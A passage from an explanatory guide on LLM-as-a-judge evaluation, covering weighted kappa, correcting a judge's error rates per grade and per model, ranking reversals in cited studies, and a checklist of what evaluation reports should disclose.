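| Judge: 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

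They agree on 75 answers, and Cohen's kappa is 0.65. Ordinary kappa treats a 2 given instead of a 3 as being just as bad as a 0 given instead of a 3. Weighted kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, counts larger gaps more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The usual weight is again the squared difference, so a gap of three grades has a weight of 9. All 25 disagreements in the table are one grade apart, which gives an average weight of 0.25. The average expected by chance is 2.58, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.25/2.58, or 0.90.

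The difference between ordinary and weighted kappa can be just as large in real data. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people agreed on 76% of 100 model decisions, with an ordinary kappa of 0.557 and a weighted kappa of 0.806. Weighted kappa requires ordered labels, so it doesn't work for a scale that includes "not attempted".

A high weighted kappa doesn't guarantee a correct pass rate. With a cut-off of 2, people pass 70 of the 100 answers and the judge passes 62, because it gives a 1 to nine answers that deserve a 2 and makes the opposite mistake only once.

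To correct all four shares, the evaluator divides each column by its total. Of the answers that deserve a 2, for example, the judge gives 30% a 1, 60% a 2 and 10% a 3. If t₀ to t₃ are the true shares of the grades, the share of answers to which the judge gives a 1 is

j₁ = 0.1t₀ + 0.7t₁ + 0.3t₂

The other rows give three similar equations. Solving all four together gives the true shares, just as solving one equation gave the true pass rate. In matrix form, j = Mt and t = M⁻¹j, where M contains the column proportions.

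This takes more labels because there are more error rates to estimate. A pass/fail scale has two, and a four-grade scale has twelve (three for each column, since the fourth follows from the others). In the example, only ten answers deserve a 1, so one different verdict among them would change an error rate by ten percentage points.

Lee and colleagues simulated the correction with six grades, 1,000 papers and 200 labels. The "weak reject" category contained 300 papers. The judge put 322 there on average, while the correction gave an average of 280, an error of about the same size in the other direction. The counts for most other categories improved, but the corrected counts varied much more from run to run than the judge's. The researchers suggest merging rare grades, or assuming that a judge never misses by more than a grade or so.

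### When error rates differ between models

These corrections assume the judge makes the same errors on every model. In the Korean study, the judge graded five models, but people checked only GPT-4o's answers. If the judge's error rates on those answers held for the other models, Exaone 3.5 7.8B's score with the relevant legal texts supplied would rise from 47% to 54%, while Qwen3-8B's would stay at 18%. But the judge tended to fail answers with more detail than the official reply, so it may have been stricter on models that write longer answers.

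Error rates can differ even if the judge treats every grade in the same way. Suppose that model Y often leaves something out, so that 10% of its answers deserve a 0, 10% a 1, 70% a 2 and 10% a 3. The judge makes the same mistakes as in the table for model X, which means it fails 30% of the answers that deserve a 2. Since Y has many more of these, the judge's sensitivity is 87% for X but only 74% for Y:

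| | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with X's pass/fail error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Model Y | 80% | 60% | 68% |

Y is better by ten points, but the judge ranks X first, and correcting the score doesn't change that order. Correcting all four grades before applying the cut-off would give the right figure for Y, unless the judge also marked Y down for its style. Collot and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as stable across datasets with different shares of correct answers, but this holds only if the correct answers are equally easy to recognise in each dataset.

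*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. Two models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final letter. It passed 99% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma 3 12B's.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference (points) | 95% interval for the difference |
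|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

(The corrected figures are medians from repeated resampling, so the differences don't match exactly.)

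Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates made the reversal much worse, because the formula divides any mismatch by J, which was only 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overstated its size.

This test was unusually hard because the judge had no reference answer and had to assess the reasoning, while the true label depended only on the final letter. Some of the judge's "strict errors" may therefore have been correct answers with poor reasoning. A judge that checks short answers against a reference should have a much higher J, which would reduce the resulting error. But on the maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, using the same error rates for both still produced a false gap of 8.9 points, even though the difference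 in J between the models was not statistically significant.

The most direct check is to have people label each model's answers to the same questions, then compare the gap between models under their labels with the gap under the judge's. Crayton used this method to compare prompts, with reference labels from a language model instead of people. Under the automatic scorer, a follow-up expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. Under the reference labels, the increase on the same 300 cases was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. In another comparison, the difference was 11.3 points under the automatic scorer and 7.0 under the reference labels. Correcting the 11.3 with error rates from a separate sample gave 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The interval was this wide because there were only 48 labelled responses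 per prompt.

If a judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting for them separately in short and long answers, then averaging the results. Otherwise, each model being graded needs its own labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends separate labels for each model, after finding that judges without an answer key tend to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially related ones.

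### What to disclose

A reader can interpret a model-graded score only if the report explains how the evaluator produced it. It should include:

- the exact version of the judge, the dates of the run, and settings such as temperature
- the full prompt, and whether the judge had a reference answer
- the scale, with the description and points for each grade, and the number of answers that received each one
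- the cut-off, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- the number of judges or runs, how the evaluator combined them, and the rule for ties
- the number of unreadable or missing verdicts for each tested model, and how they counted
- how the evaluator drew the labelled sample, who labelled it, and what they could see
- the table of judge against human labels for each tested model, with the strict and lenient error rates
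- the raw and corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty from the human labels

Missing verdicts should be counted separately for each tested model because they may not be random. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the safety filter of one judge, Fanar, disproportionately blocked responses that violated those rights. Leaving these responses out would make the tested models look better than they were.

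If the evaluator changes the judge, the prompt, the scale or the set of tested models, the old error rates may no longer apply. An evaluator who has kept the labelled answers can check a new judge or prompt on them without collecting more human labels, but will still need to label some answers from any new tested model.
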